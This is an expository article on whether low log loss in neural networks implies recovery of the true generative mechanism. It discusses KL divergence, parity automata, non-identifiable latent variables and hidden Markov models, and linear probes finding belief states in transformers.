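# Low training loss without recovery of the true generative mechanism

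## What training loss measures and what recovering a mechanism would mean

Neural networks can learn to predict data from examples alone. Large language models, the best-known case, take in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output, at each position, a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a score called the training loss. The generative mechanism of the data is the process that produced the examples, including its states, rules and hidden variables. It could be a physical system, a computer program, a board game, or people writing to one another.

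Machine-learning researchers disagree about whether a network with very low loss must have recovered the generative mechanism, partly because they use the word "recovered" differently. If low loss does imply recovery, the network's predictions should hold up in unfamiliar situations, and someone who examined its internals could hope to find the rules of the process there. If it doesn't, a low loss on familiar data supports much weaker conclusions.

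### Log loss and its floor

The usual training loss for these networks is log loss, the average loss per symbol. The loss on a symbol is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the model assigned to that symbol before seeing it. The loss is zero if q is 1, one bit if q is 1/2, and three bits if q is 1/8.

Suppose a source emits 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 with probability 0.25, each symbol independent of the others. A model with these probabilities has a loss of 0.415 bits on every 1 and 2 bits on every 0, which averages to 0.811 bits. This average is the entropy of the source, a measure of its unpredictability, and no model can achieve a lower average loss in the long run. A model that assigns 0.5 to each symbol has an average loss of 1 bit, which is 0.189 above the entropy. A model that assigns 0.9 to the symbol 1 averages 0.944 bits, and one that assigns 0.7 averages 0.820, only 0.009 above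 the entropy.

The excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, write the split as an identity. In letters, with P for the true distribution and Q for the model's,

H(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P‖Q),

where H(P, Q) is the expected log loss, H(P) the entropy, and KL(P‖Q) the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over data from P. The same identity holds for whole sequences, where the model's probabilities change with the history (the symbols so far). The KL divergence of a sequence adds up the gaps at each position, and each gap is an average over the histories that the source actually produces. A common history therefore weighs heavily, a rare one hardly at all, and an impossible one has no weight.

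The gap between a reported loss and the floor can't be calculated without knowing the entropy of the source. A loss of 0.82 bits is nearly perfect for the source above but poor for a source with an entropy of 0.5 bits, and for natural text there are only estimates of the entropy. Log loss also differs from accuracy. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) compares a model that gives the right answer of two a probability of 0.51 with one that gives it 0.49. Their losses are almost equal (0.67 and 0.71 in natural-log units), but if each model picks the answer it gives the higher probability, only the first is right.

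Log loss also measures compression. A predictor becomes a compressor through arithmetic coding, which starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and splits it into one piece per possible first symbol, each as wide as the model's probability for that symbol. The coder keeps the piece for the symbol that came, splits it again for the second symbol, and so on. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole sequence, and writing one down takes about as many bits as the model's total log loss on that sequence. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, conclude that language models are already trained to maximize compression. Mazor and colleagues show that the code is at most 2 bits longer than the log loss for each sequence. They also prove a converse: an efficient compressor whose codewords sort in the same order as its inputs yields an efficient predictor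 that is at least as good. Without that ordering, the converse fails if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, on which cryptography relies). Some compressor then shrinks certain sources exactly to their entropy, while every efficient predictor has an excess loss that grows in proportion to the length of the data.

### Three kinds of process

A semiautomaton is a finite set of states with a rule that maps the current state and the next input symbol to the next state. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) writes the rule as q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t), where q is the state and σ the input. Its simplest example is parity, which has two states, even and odd, that track whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged, so starting from even, the input 0 1 1 0 1 produces the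 states even, odd, even, even, odd. In the usual training task, the network reads the string and outputs the state after each symbol. The input fully determines the correct outputs, so the lowest possible loss is zero.

In a hidden Markov model, the process itself is random. Its hidden states change at random, and each emits symbols with its own probabilities. For example, a dealer might have two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that is fair. After each toss the dealer swaps coins with probability 0.1, and an observer sees only the tosses. If the observer initially considers both coins equally likely, the probability of heads is 0.70. One head makes the biased coin more likely, and after allowing for a possible swap, the probability of heads on the next toss is about 0.746. The best predictor updates the probability of each coin after every toss, but it cannot determine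 for certain which coin is in use, and its loss stays well above zero.

The latent-variable model, which need not involve time, generates each data point by applying a fixed function to hidden quantities, often with added noise. For example, suppose every student has a mathematical and a verbal ability that nobody measures directly. A student's physics mark is 0.8 times their mathematical ability plus 0.2 times their verbal ability plus random noise, and the history and chemistry marks use other weights. A model predicts the marks well if it captures how they vary together, even if its internal variables don't correspond to the two abilities.

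### Grades of recovery

"The network has recovered the mechanism" can mean several things, and parity is simple enough to pull them apart.

The weakest is that the network predicts correctly on typical inputs, meaning inputs from the same source as the training inputs. Liu and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to track 19 different semiautomata on random strings of 100 symbols. For every finite automaton they tried, including parity, the best of 20 training runs scored above 99% on new strings.

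Behavioural recovery requires correct predictions on every valid input, including inputs that are rare or absent in training, and the transformers trained on parity did not achieve it. Each symbol in the training strings was a 1 with probability one half. Accuracy dropped as the researchers moved that probability away from one half, and it dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates a memory symbol by symbol, kept perfect accuracy throughout. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers may count the 1s and then convert the count to odd or even, having learned the conversion only for counts that appeared in training. When they plotted accuracy against the number of 1s, the failures occurred at unfamiliar counts.

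Such a fault can add very little to the loss. Among random strings of 100 fair bits, about one in 25,000 has 70 or more 1s. A network that gave the right answer for every count up to 69, and gave each answer a probability of one half for higher counts, would have an average loss of 0.00004 bits on its final answer.

Even if the conversion worked for every count, so that the network had full behavioural recovery, it could still lack state recovery. State recovery requires the model to represent two histories the same way exactly when they leave the true process in the same state. The parity automaton is in the state "even" after both 11 and 1111, but the counting network holds a 2 after the first and a 4 after the second. A test on outputs alone would not detect this difference, because the network's answers after 11 and 1111 agree for every continuation. Researchers can find it only by examining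 the internal variables, so it matters which test they ran.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) applies both kinds of test to language models further trained to write plans. It uses linear probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, to look for the state and for whether an action is valid. It also checks whether the models' output probabilities distinguish valid actions from invalid ones. In a hidden Markov model, the history never determines which state the process is in, so recovery has to mean recovering the probability of each state given the history, like the observer's running odds on the two coins.

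Latent recovery is stricter than state recovery because the network's internal variables must match the hidden variables one for one, up to relabelling such as swapping the names "odd" and "even". Suppose a process has two parity switches, one that flips at every letter A and one that flips at every letter B. A network might store whether the number of As is odd and whether the total number of letters is odd. Those two bits distinguish the same four states as the switches, so state recovery holds. But the second bit depends on both switches, and neither bit corresponds to the B switch alone. With continuous hidden variables, the mixing can be a rotation, as when a model of the exam marks finds two abilities that are each a mixture of the real ones.

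A network that holds the right bit after every symbol may still have computed it differently from the true process. "Same computation" means that the model goes through the same steps as the true process, which for parity means reading the symbols in order and either flipping the bit or leaving it alone at each one. Someone could instead find the parity of each pair of symbols, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, finishing 100 symbols in seven rounds. Transformers can use similar methods with few layers.

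These grades are not strictly ordered. A network could carry the correct parity bit in an early layer and still give wrong answers because later layers misuse it. A probe would then find the state even though the network failed every behavioural test.

### The argument from low loss to recovery

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known statement of the optimistic view in March 2023. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that predicting the next token well requires understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He argued that the statistics of text come from people, who have thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that compressing those statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them. Earlier that month he had told Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, that the network learns "some representation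 of the process that produced the text" (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023).

Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The best possible predictor must match the true conditional distribution: after every history that the source can produce, it gives each next symbol its true probability.
2. The true generative mechanism is the only way to compute those probabilities, or at least the shortest.
3. Training finds that way of computing them.
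4. The loss that real networks reach is close enough to the floor for the previous steps to apply to them.

If all four hold, a network with low loss contains the generative mechanism.

Premise 1 holds because KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree. The premise covers only histories that have some chance of occurring.

Premise 2 has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the true mechanism is the only way to get the probabilities right, so any successful training method must find it. In the weak version, it is only the shortest way, so the argument also needs training to favour short solutions. The interest in shortness comes from an older theory of ideal prediction. In an August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in the forum post *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, Sutskever describes the ultimate compressor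 as the shortest program that outputs the data. No algorithm can find that program in general. Delétang and colleagues describe a related ideal, the Solomonoff predictor, which mixes all programmable predictors and gives one of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). Its total loss on any sequence exceeds that of any single predictor in the mixture by at most that predictor's length. If a program of 10,000 bits computes the true probabilities, the mixture's total loss is at most 10,000 bits higher than that program's, however long the data. This guarantee covers the mixture's predictions but doesn't identify which program in the mixture is responsible for them.

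*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) states that if one consistent underlying mechanism generated all the data, higher compression implies a representation closer to that mechanism. The thesis also notes that nobody has a straightforward way to measure the relevant compression.

Sutskever supports premise 3 with an analogy. In the Simons talk, he argues that neural networks can simulate small programs, so gradient descent (the procedure that nudges the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss) amounts to a search over programs. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) expresses this idea as a formula in which learning minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to encode the data with the model's help. Its analysis assumes that networks reach this minimum on average. Delétang and colleagues found that Meta's 7-billion-parameter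 Llama 2 model compressed a billion bytes of English Wikipedia to 8.9% of their size, but to 1,408.9% once they counted the model's own parameters at two bytes each. Defenders of the premise must therefore measure a network's length by something other than the size of its file, such as the simplicity of the function it computes.

Premise 4 is an empirical claim about particular networks. Assessing it requires the measured loss, an estimate of the source's entropy, and a judgment about how small the gap between them must be.

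In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, argues that likelihood is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the data, and raising it is the same as lowering log loss. He argues that it is unnecessary because improbable things happen, such as somebody winning the lottery, and insufficient because a falsehood becomes probable if people repeat it often enough. For example, a model whose training text repeatedly says that the capital of France is Berlin lowers its training loss by predicting "Berlin". Lopez-Paz would instead judge a statement by whether it stays constant across changes of source, setting and perspective.

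Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a version of the Berlin case experimentally. He trained small transformers on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed one systematic false rule, the models gave the correct ones between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability, where 50% means no preference. He attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the errors were random, the largest model in that comparison, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solution 59.0%. The models did favor the correct solutions over a false rule constructed differently, so consistency alone does not determine which solution they favor. Two experiments meant to show that compression drives the preference did not show it.

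Recovering a generative mechanism is different from learning the truth about the world, though. Writers who repeat a falsehood generated the Berlin corpus, and a model that predicts "Berlin" may have modeled those writers accurately. Lopez-Paz addresses mechanisms directly when he claims that many functions can reach a low training loss, perhaps none of them the true one. A transformer with zero loss on sums of 3-digit binary numbers may have learned a table of answers instead of the carrying rule, and it may then fail on 4-digit numbers, where the training objective doesn't constrain its output.

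He also argues that a model of the true process can have higher training error than another model, using an example from earlier work on invariant learning. Y equals its cause X₁ plus noise, and X₂ equals Y plus separate noise. If both noises have variance 1, predicting Y from X₁ alone gives a mean squared error of 1, while using X₂ as well cuts it to 0.5. The coefficients of the two-input rule depend on the noise level, so a rule fitted at one level is wrong at another, while the causal rule stays the same. The example counts less against premise 1 than it seems to, because someone who knew the whole process, including how X₂ arises, would derive the two-input rule for that noise level. It does show that training error in one setting favours the rule that exploits that setting.

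The main counterpoint Lopez-Paz acknowledges is the scaling hypothesis, which holds that with enough data, the training data would cover every correlation under every circumstance, and the model would retain only the stable ones. He answers that the world keeps producing new circumstances, so people always use a model partly outside the conditions it was trained under.

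## Different hidden causes behind the same data

Sutskever's argument requires the true mechanism to be the only way, or at least the shortest way, to compute the right probabilities. The "only way" version fails even for a model with no excess loss, because two processes with different hidden variables can give every possible observation the same probability. The KL divergence between them is then zero, and neither more data nor more training on log loss can favour one over the other. Statisticians call a feature of a process identifiable if the data distribution alone determines it, and hidden variables often are not identifiable.

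### Rotating two Gaussian variables

The exam marks give a simple case. Suppose mathematical ability m and verbal ability v are independent across students, and each follows the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Their joint density is

p(m, v) = (1/2π) · exp(−(m² + v²)/2).

This depends only on m² + v², the squared distance from the origin, so the contours of the density are circles. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

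a = (m + v)/√2 and b = (v − m)/√2.

A rotation preserves distances and areas, so a² + b² equals m² + v², and a and b have the same joint density as m and v. This means a and b are also independent standard Gaussians. One could call a "general ability" and b "leaning towards the verbal".

Both descriptions give the marks the same distribution. The physics mark was 0.8m + 0.2v plus noise, which in the new variables is 0.71a − 0.42b plus the same noise. If the history mark is 0.3m + 0.7v plus noise, it becomes 0.71a + 0.28b plus its noise. Before noise, the physics mark has a variance of 0.68 and a covariance with history of 0.38 under both descriptions, and for Gaussian marks with mean zero, the variances and covariances determine the whole distribution. Rotating by any other angle would work as well as 45 degrees, so there are infinitely many such descriptions.

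The difference still matters to anyone who wants to act on the hidden variables. If tutoring raises m by one unit without changing v, physics marks rise by 0.8 and history marks by 0.3. If it raises a by one unit, both rise by 0.71. We can't tell from a model fitted to the marks which of these changes a tutor can make.

### Any independent variables

Rotation alone leaves the distribution unchanged only because Gaussian contours are circles. If two independent variables are spread evenly over a square, a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond, and the change would be visible in the data. Independent component analysis uses this lack of rotational symmetry to recover independent sources from their mixtures when the mixing is linear and the sources are not Gaussian.

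If the step from hidden variables to data can be nonlinear, the asymmetry no longer helps. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved this for any two or more independent variables that have a density. Their proof builds a function f in four steps:

1. Replace each variable by its cumulative probability, the chance of a value at or below it. Each variable is now uniform between 0 and 1.
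2. Apply the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative curve to each one, which turns it into a standard Gaussian.
3. Multiply the list of variables by a matrix A that rotates or reflects it and has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

If g is the first step and h is the second, the full map is f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))). Its output has exactly the same distribution as its input, because multiplying by A in step 3 keeps independent Gaussians independent and Gaussian, and the last step reverses the first two.

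Suppose two variables are uniform between 0 and 1 and take the values 0.9 and 0.5. Step 2 turns these into 1.28 and 0, the 45-degree rotation gives 0.91 and −0.91, and step 4 gives 0.82 and 0.18. If the second variable were 0.6 instead, the result would be 0.86 and 0.23, so changing one original variable changes both new ones.

This happens for every pair of coordinates. Steps 1, 2 and 4 transform each variable separately, and their slopes are almost never zero. By the chain rule, the effect of old variable j on new variable i is the matrix entry A_ij times those slopes, and no entry of A is zero. Locatello and colleagues call the old and new variables "completely entangled". The term includes weak mixing, since A can be close to the identity as long as every entry is nonzero.

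The true process draws hidden variables z and produces an observation x from them. A rival model built from f draws its hidden variables from the same distribution, applies the inverse of f, and then produces x as the true process does. Both give the same distribution over x. A network whose internal variables match z one for one mixes the rival's variables, and a network that matches the rival's variables one for one mixes z. Locatello and colleagues' follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the problem persists even with infinite data.

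Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen established the basic impossibility in 1999, in work on nonlinear independent component analysis. Locatello and colleagues credit them and say their own addition is an explicit construction of fully entangled variables. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues reuse a different construction from the 1999 paper in *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022). They spread points evenly over a square of side 2 and rotate each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. With the settings they plot, points near the centre turn by about 186 degrees, points at radius 0.45 by about 93 degrees, and points beyond radius 0.9 do not move. Each ring of points rotates as a whole, so the square stays evenly filled.

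Ghosh and colleagues used this swirl as a counterexample to a published theorem. Yixin Wang and Michael Jordan had claimed in 2021 that hidden variables are identifiable, up to reordering and rescaling, if their possible values fill a rectangular region. But the original and swirled points fill the same square. Wang and Jordan then added an assumption in a revised version, though Ghosh and colleagues found it unclear what this assumption implies about the process that generates the data.

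### What happens when networks try

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether practical methods can separate the true factors despite the theorem. They used six published variants of the variational autoencoder, which pairs an encoder network that compresses each image into a few numbers (ten, here) with a decoder network that reconstructs the image from them. Each variant adds a penalty to the training loss that should push each number towards a separate factor, such as an object's position or size. The researchers trained each variant at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds (arbitrary numbers that set the network's starting parameters) on seven image datasets whose true factors they knew. They scored the resulting models, more than 12,000 in total, with six measures of how well the numbers separate the factors.

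The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the researchers attribute the rest to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored better than a run with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

They then looked for a way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Quantities available during training, including the reconstruction error and the likelihood bound that the methods optimise, had no consistent relationship with the scores. Settings chosen on one image set and applied to another matched or beat a random choice in 59.3% of trials when the measure stayed the same, and in 54.9% when the measure changed too.

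A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, covers over 14,000 models and eight image sets. Its measures sometimes give different results about which models separate the factors, which makes it harder to claim that a particular run succeeded.

These experiments show that the built-in biases of six methods were too weak to determine the outcome on simple synthetic images. They don't test the theorem, which doesn't predict how often a method succeeds on a given kind of image. The researchers fixed the penalty strengths in advance and note that some methods might have done better with other values.

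Locatello and colleagues note that their theorem concerns arbitrary data, and that real processes may have structure that a well-chosen bias can use. For this to work, the method must prefer some solutions over others, and the data must come from a process that the preferred solutions match. For the exam marks, a preference for models in which each subject depends mainly on one ability could select m and v over a and b, but only if real subjects work that way. Extra information about each example, or experiments on the process, can also restore identifiability in some settings.

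### Hidden Markov models with the same output

Hidden Markov models have the same problem, and even the number of hidden states can be wrong. Suppose the two-state parity automaton generates symbols by either emitting 0 and keeping its state or emitting 1 and switching, each with probability one half. Its output is a sequence of fair, independent bits, and a one-state machine that flips a fair coin at each step produces output with exactly the same distribution.

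A network that always assigns probability one half to each bit has a log loss of 1 bit per symbol on this data. This is the lowest possible loss, so tracking the parity would not reduce it. The transformers in Liu and colleagues' experiments learned something about parity because their training task required them to output the state after each symbol.

Matching the number of states doesn't remove the ambiguity either. Take the earlier dealer, who swaps between a 90% coin and a fair one with probability 0.1 after each toss. A rival dealer has one coin that lands heads 86% of the time and another that lands heads 54% of the time, and swaps with a probability that depends on the toss:

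| Coin in use | Chance of swapping after heads | Chance of swapping after tails |
|---|---|---|
| 86% heads | 0.058 | 0.357 |
| 54% heads | 0.167 | 0.022 |

If the rival is equally likely to start with either coin, the chance of heads is the same as with the first dealer, 0.70 on the first toss and 0.746 on the second if the first was heads. All longer sequences also have the same probability under both dealers. The rival uses the 86% coin exactly when the first dealer used the biased coin on the previous toss, so the rival's hidden state lags one step behind. Someone who sees only the tosses can't tell whether a 90% coin exists.

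Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that if one hidden Markov model can generate a process, infinitely many others can too.

### What the distribution does fix

All these machines assign the same probability to every continuation after every history. Two histories are in the same predictive state if each possible continuation has the same probability after both. This definition uses only the data distribution, so predictive states are identifiable. The parity machine has two hidden states but only one predictive state, because no history of fair bits changes the forecast.

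Two predictive states can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. Shai and colleagues use a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, coin flip, with an observer who doesn't know where in the pattern the sequence began. After 01, the next symbol is the coin flip, and the one after it is always 0. After 10, either the 1 or the 0 could have been the flip, with equal odds. The next symbol is again 0 or 1, each with probability one half, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A predictor that merged 01 and 10 would predict the next symbol equally well but the one after it less accurately.

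An optimal predictor may also need many more predictive states than the source has hidden states. The Mess3 process, which Shai and colleagues use, has three hidden states, but the probabilities an observer assigns to them can take infinitely many values. So a network that predicts perfectly has to represent distinctions that are not in the generator, and it can ignore some of the generator's own distinctions, as with parity.

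Researchers call the observer's probabilities over the hidden states a belief state. The two dealers' belief states hold different numbers. After one head, the probability that the next toss uses the 90% coin is 0.614, while the probability for the rival's 86% coin is 0.643. After every history, the first number equals 0.1 plus 0.8 times the second. If neither machine has redundant states, the forecasts determine the belief state up to a change of coordinates of this kind. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) show in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* how to remove redundancy by discarding any difference between belief states that has no effect on any future probability.

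A similar result covers the internal vectors of common next-token models. These models compute a vector f(x) from the history x, store a vector g(y) for each token y, and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′, gives the same probabilities. Comparing each token y with a reference token y₀ cancels the scaling constants and leaves

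f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)).

If the vectors have d components and d of the differences on each side are linearly independent, these equations can be solved to give f(x) = B f′(x), with the same matrix B for all histories. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved a result of this type for a large family of models in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Identifiability strictly concerns the limit of unlimited data and computation, so they also trained finite models, and found that the learned vectors came closer to agreeing up to a linear map as the models and datasets grew.

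Some properties stay the same under any such map. If the difference between the vectors for two histories is parallel to the difference between the vectors for two others, the differences remain parallel after multiplication by B, so this property holds in all the equivalent models or in none. *All or None* (2024) studies identifiable linear properties of this kind in language modelling.

The guarantee does not ensure latent recovery. It applies only to the final vector, from which the model computes its probabilities, and does not constrain the earlier layers. The matrix B can also be a 45-degree rotation, so one model can store m and v while another with identical predictions stores a and b.

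### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers trained only to predict the next symbol represent belief states. They trained a small transformer on Mess3 sequences, for which they could calculate the correct probabilities of the three hidden states after every history. They then fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in its final layer to those probabilities. The correct probabilities form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, and the fitted points reproduced it. When they shuffled which probabilities belonged to which history, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

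The researchers used a second process to test whether the network stores more than its next prediction. The process emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ, and it has 36 belief states, many with the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched the distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). No single layer held the whole pattern, so the researchers had to combine all the layers to recover it.

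Zero excess loss doesn't require a linear representation of the belief states. A network must keep the information needed for later predictions, but not necessarily in a form that a linear map can read. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second process perfectly without such a representation. The experiments are therefore evidence about what training tends to find. They don't establish how the network updates its beliefs, and they used sources with only three to five hidden states.

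Riechers and colleagues later extended the finding by training several kinds of network, including transformers and recurrent networks, on a process that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate. A single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate this process when measured repeatedly. The networks' activations mapped linearly onto the possible states of the qubit, and the angles between states matched almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.99). The match to a conventional approximation based on the last three symbols was much weaker (R² between 0.42 and 0.56).

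A hidden Markov model with infinitely many states would generate exactly the same data as the qubit. The qubit provides compact coordinates for the forecasts, but finding those coordinates in a network is no evidence that a qubit produced its training data.

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied six openly available language models with no special training, rather than small networks. They prompted each with sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. Late in the sequences, linear probes recovered the belief states, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across models and sources. For two of the four families of sources, the probes did better than the next-symbol probabilities alone could explain. When the researchers changed the activations to encode a different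 belief state, the language models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new state. Inserting an unrelated belief state did not have this effect.

In three of the four main examples, probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each symbol depended on at most the one before it, so part of the raw score is not specific to the source. The next-symbol probabilities are a linear function of the belief state, and Balcells and colleagues could not establish whether the rest of the stored belief, beyond what determines these probabilities, affects predictions further ahead. One model's predictions were typically as accurate as those of a predictor using only the last three to five symbols, even though the belief states were easy to read from its activations.

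Shai and colleagues expect the belief states in a transformer to be those of a minimal machine for the process, which may not be the machine that produced the data. A linear probe can't distinguish between minimal machines whose beliefs are linear functions of each other. If a probe predicts the odds on the 90% coin with an R² of 0.95, another will predict the odds on the rival's 86% coin with the same R², because the second quantity is a rescaled copy of the first. The probe therefore supports the claim that the network tracks what the history implies about the future, but it doesn't establish which coins the dealer owns.

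Models with matching belief states may still compute them differently. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) treats the belief geometry as common to different architectures, and explains the transformer's intermediate activations by how its attention layers, which combine information from earlier positions, build up that geometry.

### Learning what every explanation shares

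When several hidden causes fit the data, a learner can also look for a description that is correct for all of them. Peng (2026), in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations*, shows how to do this for hidden sets of binary strings. The learner receives random members of a copy of the hidden set that is missing some strings and contains some false ones. These changes number at most a fraction η of the hidden set's size.

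Suppose the hidden set must be a linear subspace (a set that contains the bitwise sum of any two of its members) or a shifted copy of one. The learner sees 00 and 01, and up to half the strings may have changed. The hidden set could be just these two strings, or all four two-bit strings with 10 and 11 deleted. More samples will not distinguish the two possibilities. But the subspace {00, 01} describes both, because one copy covers the first possibility and two shifted copies cover the second.

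Peng proves that a single subspace of this kind always exists for a broader class of hidden sets, and that a learner can find it with a number of samples polynomial in the length of the strings. The subspace is no larger than any set compatible with the data, and a limited number of shifted copies of the subspace cover each such set. The limit grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η), and Peng shows by example that this growth is unavoidable.

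The method that achieves this searches through exponentially many candidates. Peng also shows that no efficient algorithm can achieve it from samples alone if learning parities from noisy examples, a standard problem, is as hard as cryptographers believe. This holds even when corruption is below one third and only one subspace or shifted copy fits the data. The samples then determine the hidden set, but under the same assumption an efficient learner can't find even a rough description of it.

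## Small differences in loss, large differences in structure

The models in the previous section had no excess loss, but trained networks nearly always have some. Log loss is an average, so it can be very close to its minimum even when a model is missing an entire part of the mechanism. This is a problem for premise 4 of Sutskever's argument, which is that the excess loss is too small to matter.

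### A rule that seldom applies

Suppose a rule affects one token in 100,000. Whenever it applies, a model that hasn't learned it gives the correct token 1/32 of the probability it should, which adds 5 bits of loss. Averaged over all tokens, the excess loss is 0.00005 bits per token. A test set of a million tokens would contain about ten such cases, which would add about 50 bits to a total loss of 3 million bits, assuming 3 bits per token.

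By the same arithmetic, a parameter change during training that destroys the rule but saves 0.0001 bits per token on common words lowers the loss. *Better Language Model with Hypernym Class Prediction* (2022) compares two language models with the same architecture and slightly different training settings. The model with the better overall score did better at every level of word frequency except the rarest, which may reflect this kind of trade-off. The researchers suggest that tuning may have improved performance on frequent words at the expense of rare ones. They also found that longer training made their baseline model worse on rare tokens.

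Common words generally contribute much of the average loss. In *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit different kinds of text, 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss.

### One direction among thousands

If each data point has many dimensions, a hidden factor can also influence every data point and still account for very little of the loss. Maillard and Goldt (2026) work this out exactly for a simple case in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*.

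Maillard and Goldt started from an experiment by Zahra Kadkhodaie, Florentin Guth and colleagues on diffusion models, networks that turn random noise into an image by removing the noise step by step. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two such models on sets of celebrity photographs that had no image in common. When the sets were large enough, the two models turned the same noise into almost the same image. Kadkhodaie and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that the models had learned the distribution of the data rather than memorised examples. Maillard and Goldt asked what the agreement implies about the hidden factors.

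In their data model, each data point is a list of d numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

Σ* = I + β u uᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, u is a vector of length 1, and β is the signal strength. The data have variance 1 + β along u and 1 along every perpendicular direction, so u represents the main hidden factor. In a social network, for instance, the entries of u could encode which community each person belongs to.

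The generative model estimates the covariance matrix from n training points, optionally adds a small constant to all the variances, and produces a new point by multiplying random noise by the square root of the resulting matrix. Maillard and Goldt track three quantities as n grows.

Memorisation, m, is the cosine similarity between a generated point and the training point most like it, averaged over the noise. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, and all three measures ignore its sign. With one training point, m is 1. Without the added constant, m falls to roughly √(2 ln n / n) with n training points, which is 0.30 at 100 points and 0.12 at 1,000, regardless of the data's dimension.

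Following the comparison by Kadkhodaie and colleagues, convergence, q, is the cosine similarity between the outputs of two models trained on separate datasets and given the same noise. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 once n is comparable to d.

Latent recovery, Q, is the cosine similarity between the two models' leading directions, meaning the direction in which each model's estimated variance is largest. Write γ for n/d, the number of samples per dimension. In the limit of many dimensions, Q is zero as long as γ is below 1/β². Above that threshold,

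Q = (β²γ − 1) / (β(1 + βγ)).

For β = 0.5 the threshold is 1/0.25 = 4 samples per dimension. At 8 samples per dimension, Q is (2 − 1)/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4. Each model's own overlap with the true direction is the square root of Q, here 0.63, which corresponds to an angle of about 51 degrees. The formulas for q and Q, with no added constant, give these values:

| Samples per dimension | Convergence q | Agreement on leading direction Q | Overlap of each model with u |
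|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

So at 4 samples per dimension, two models produce nearly the same output from the same noise, but neither model's leading direction contains any information about u.

The threshold comes from sampling noise. With 4 samples per dimension, chance alone pushes the estimated variance in some directions up to 2.25, although the true variance there is 1. The true variance along u is only 1.5, so the leading direction of the estimate is due to chance, and a second sample would give a different one. At 8 samples per dimension, noise pushes estimates only up to 1.83, and a direction partly aligned with u stands out with an estimated variance of 1.88.

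A stronger factor can reverse the order. With β = 2, the models start to find u at a threshold of 0.25 samples per dimension, where q is only 0.23, well before their outputs agree.

### Why the loss barely registers the missing direction

For the model without the added constant, multiplying every data point by the inverse square root of Σ* turns the true distribution into a standard Gaussian and the model's distribution into the one it would have estimated from standard Gaussian noise. Neither new distribution involves β or u, and invertible transformations of the data leave KL divergence unchanged, so the KL divergence between model and truth is the same whether the data contained a strong hidden direction or none. Maillard and Goldt also show that the KL divergence per dimension has a lower bound of −½ ln q and an upper bound proportional to 1 − q. To leading order, q doesn't depend on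 β either, because u affects only one of the d variances.

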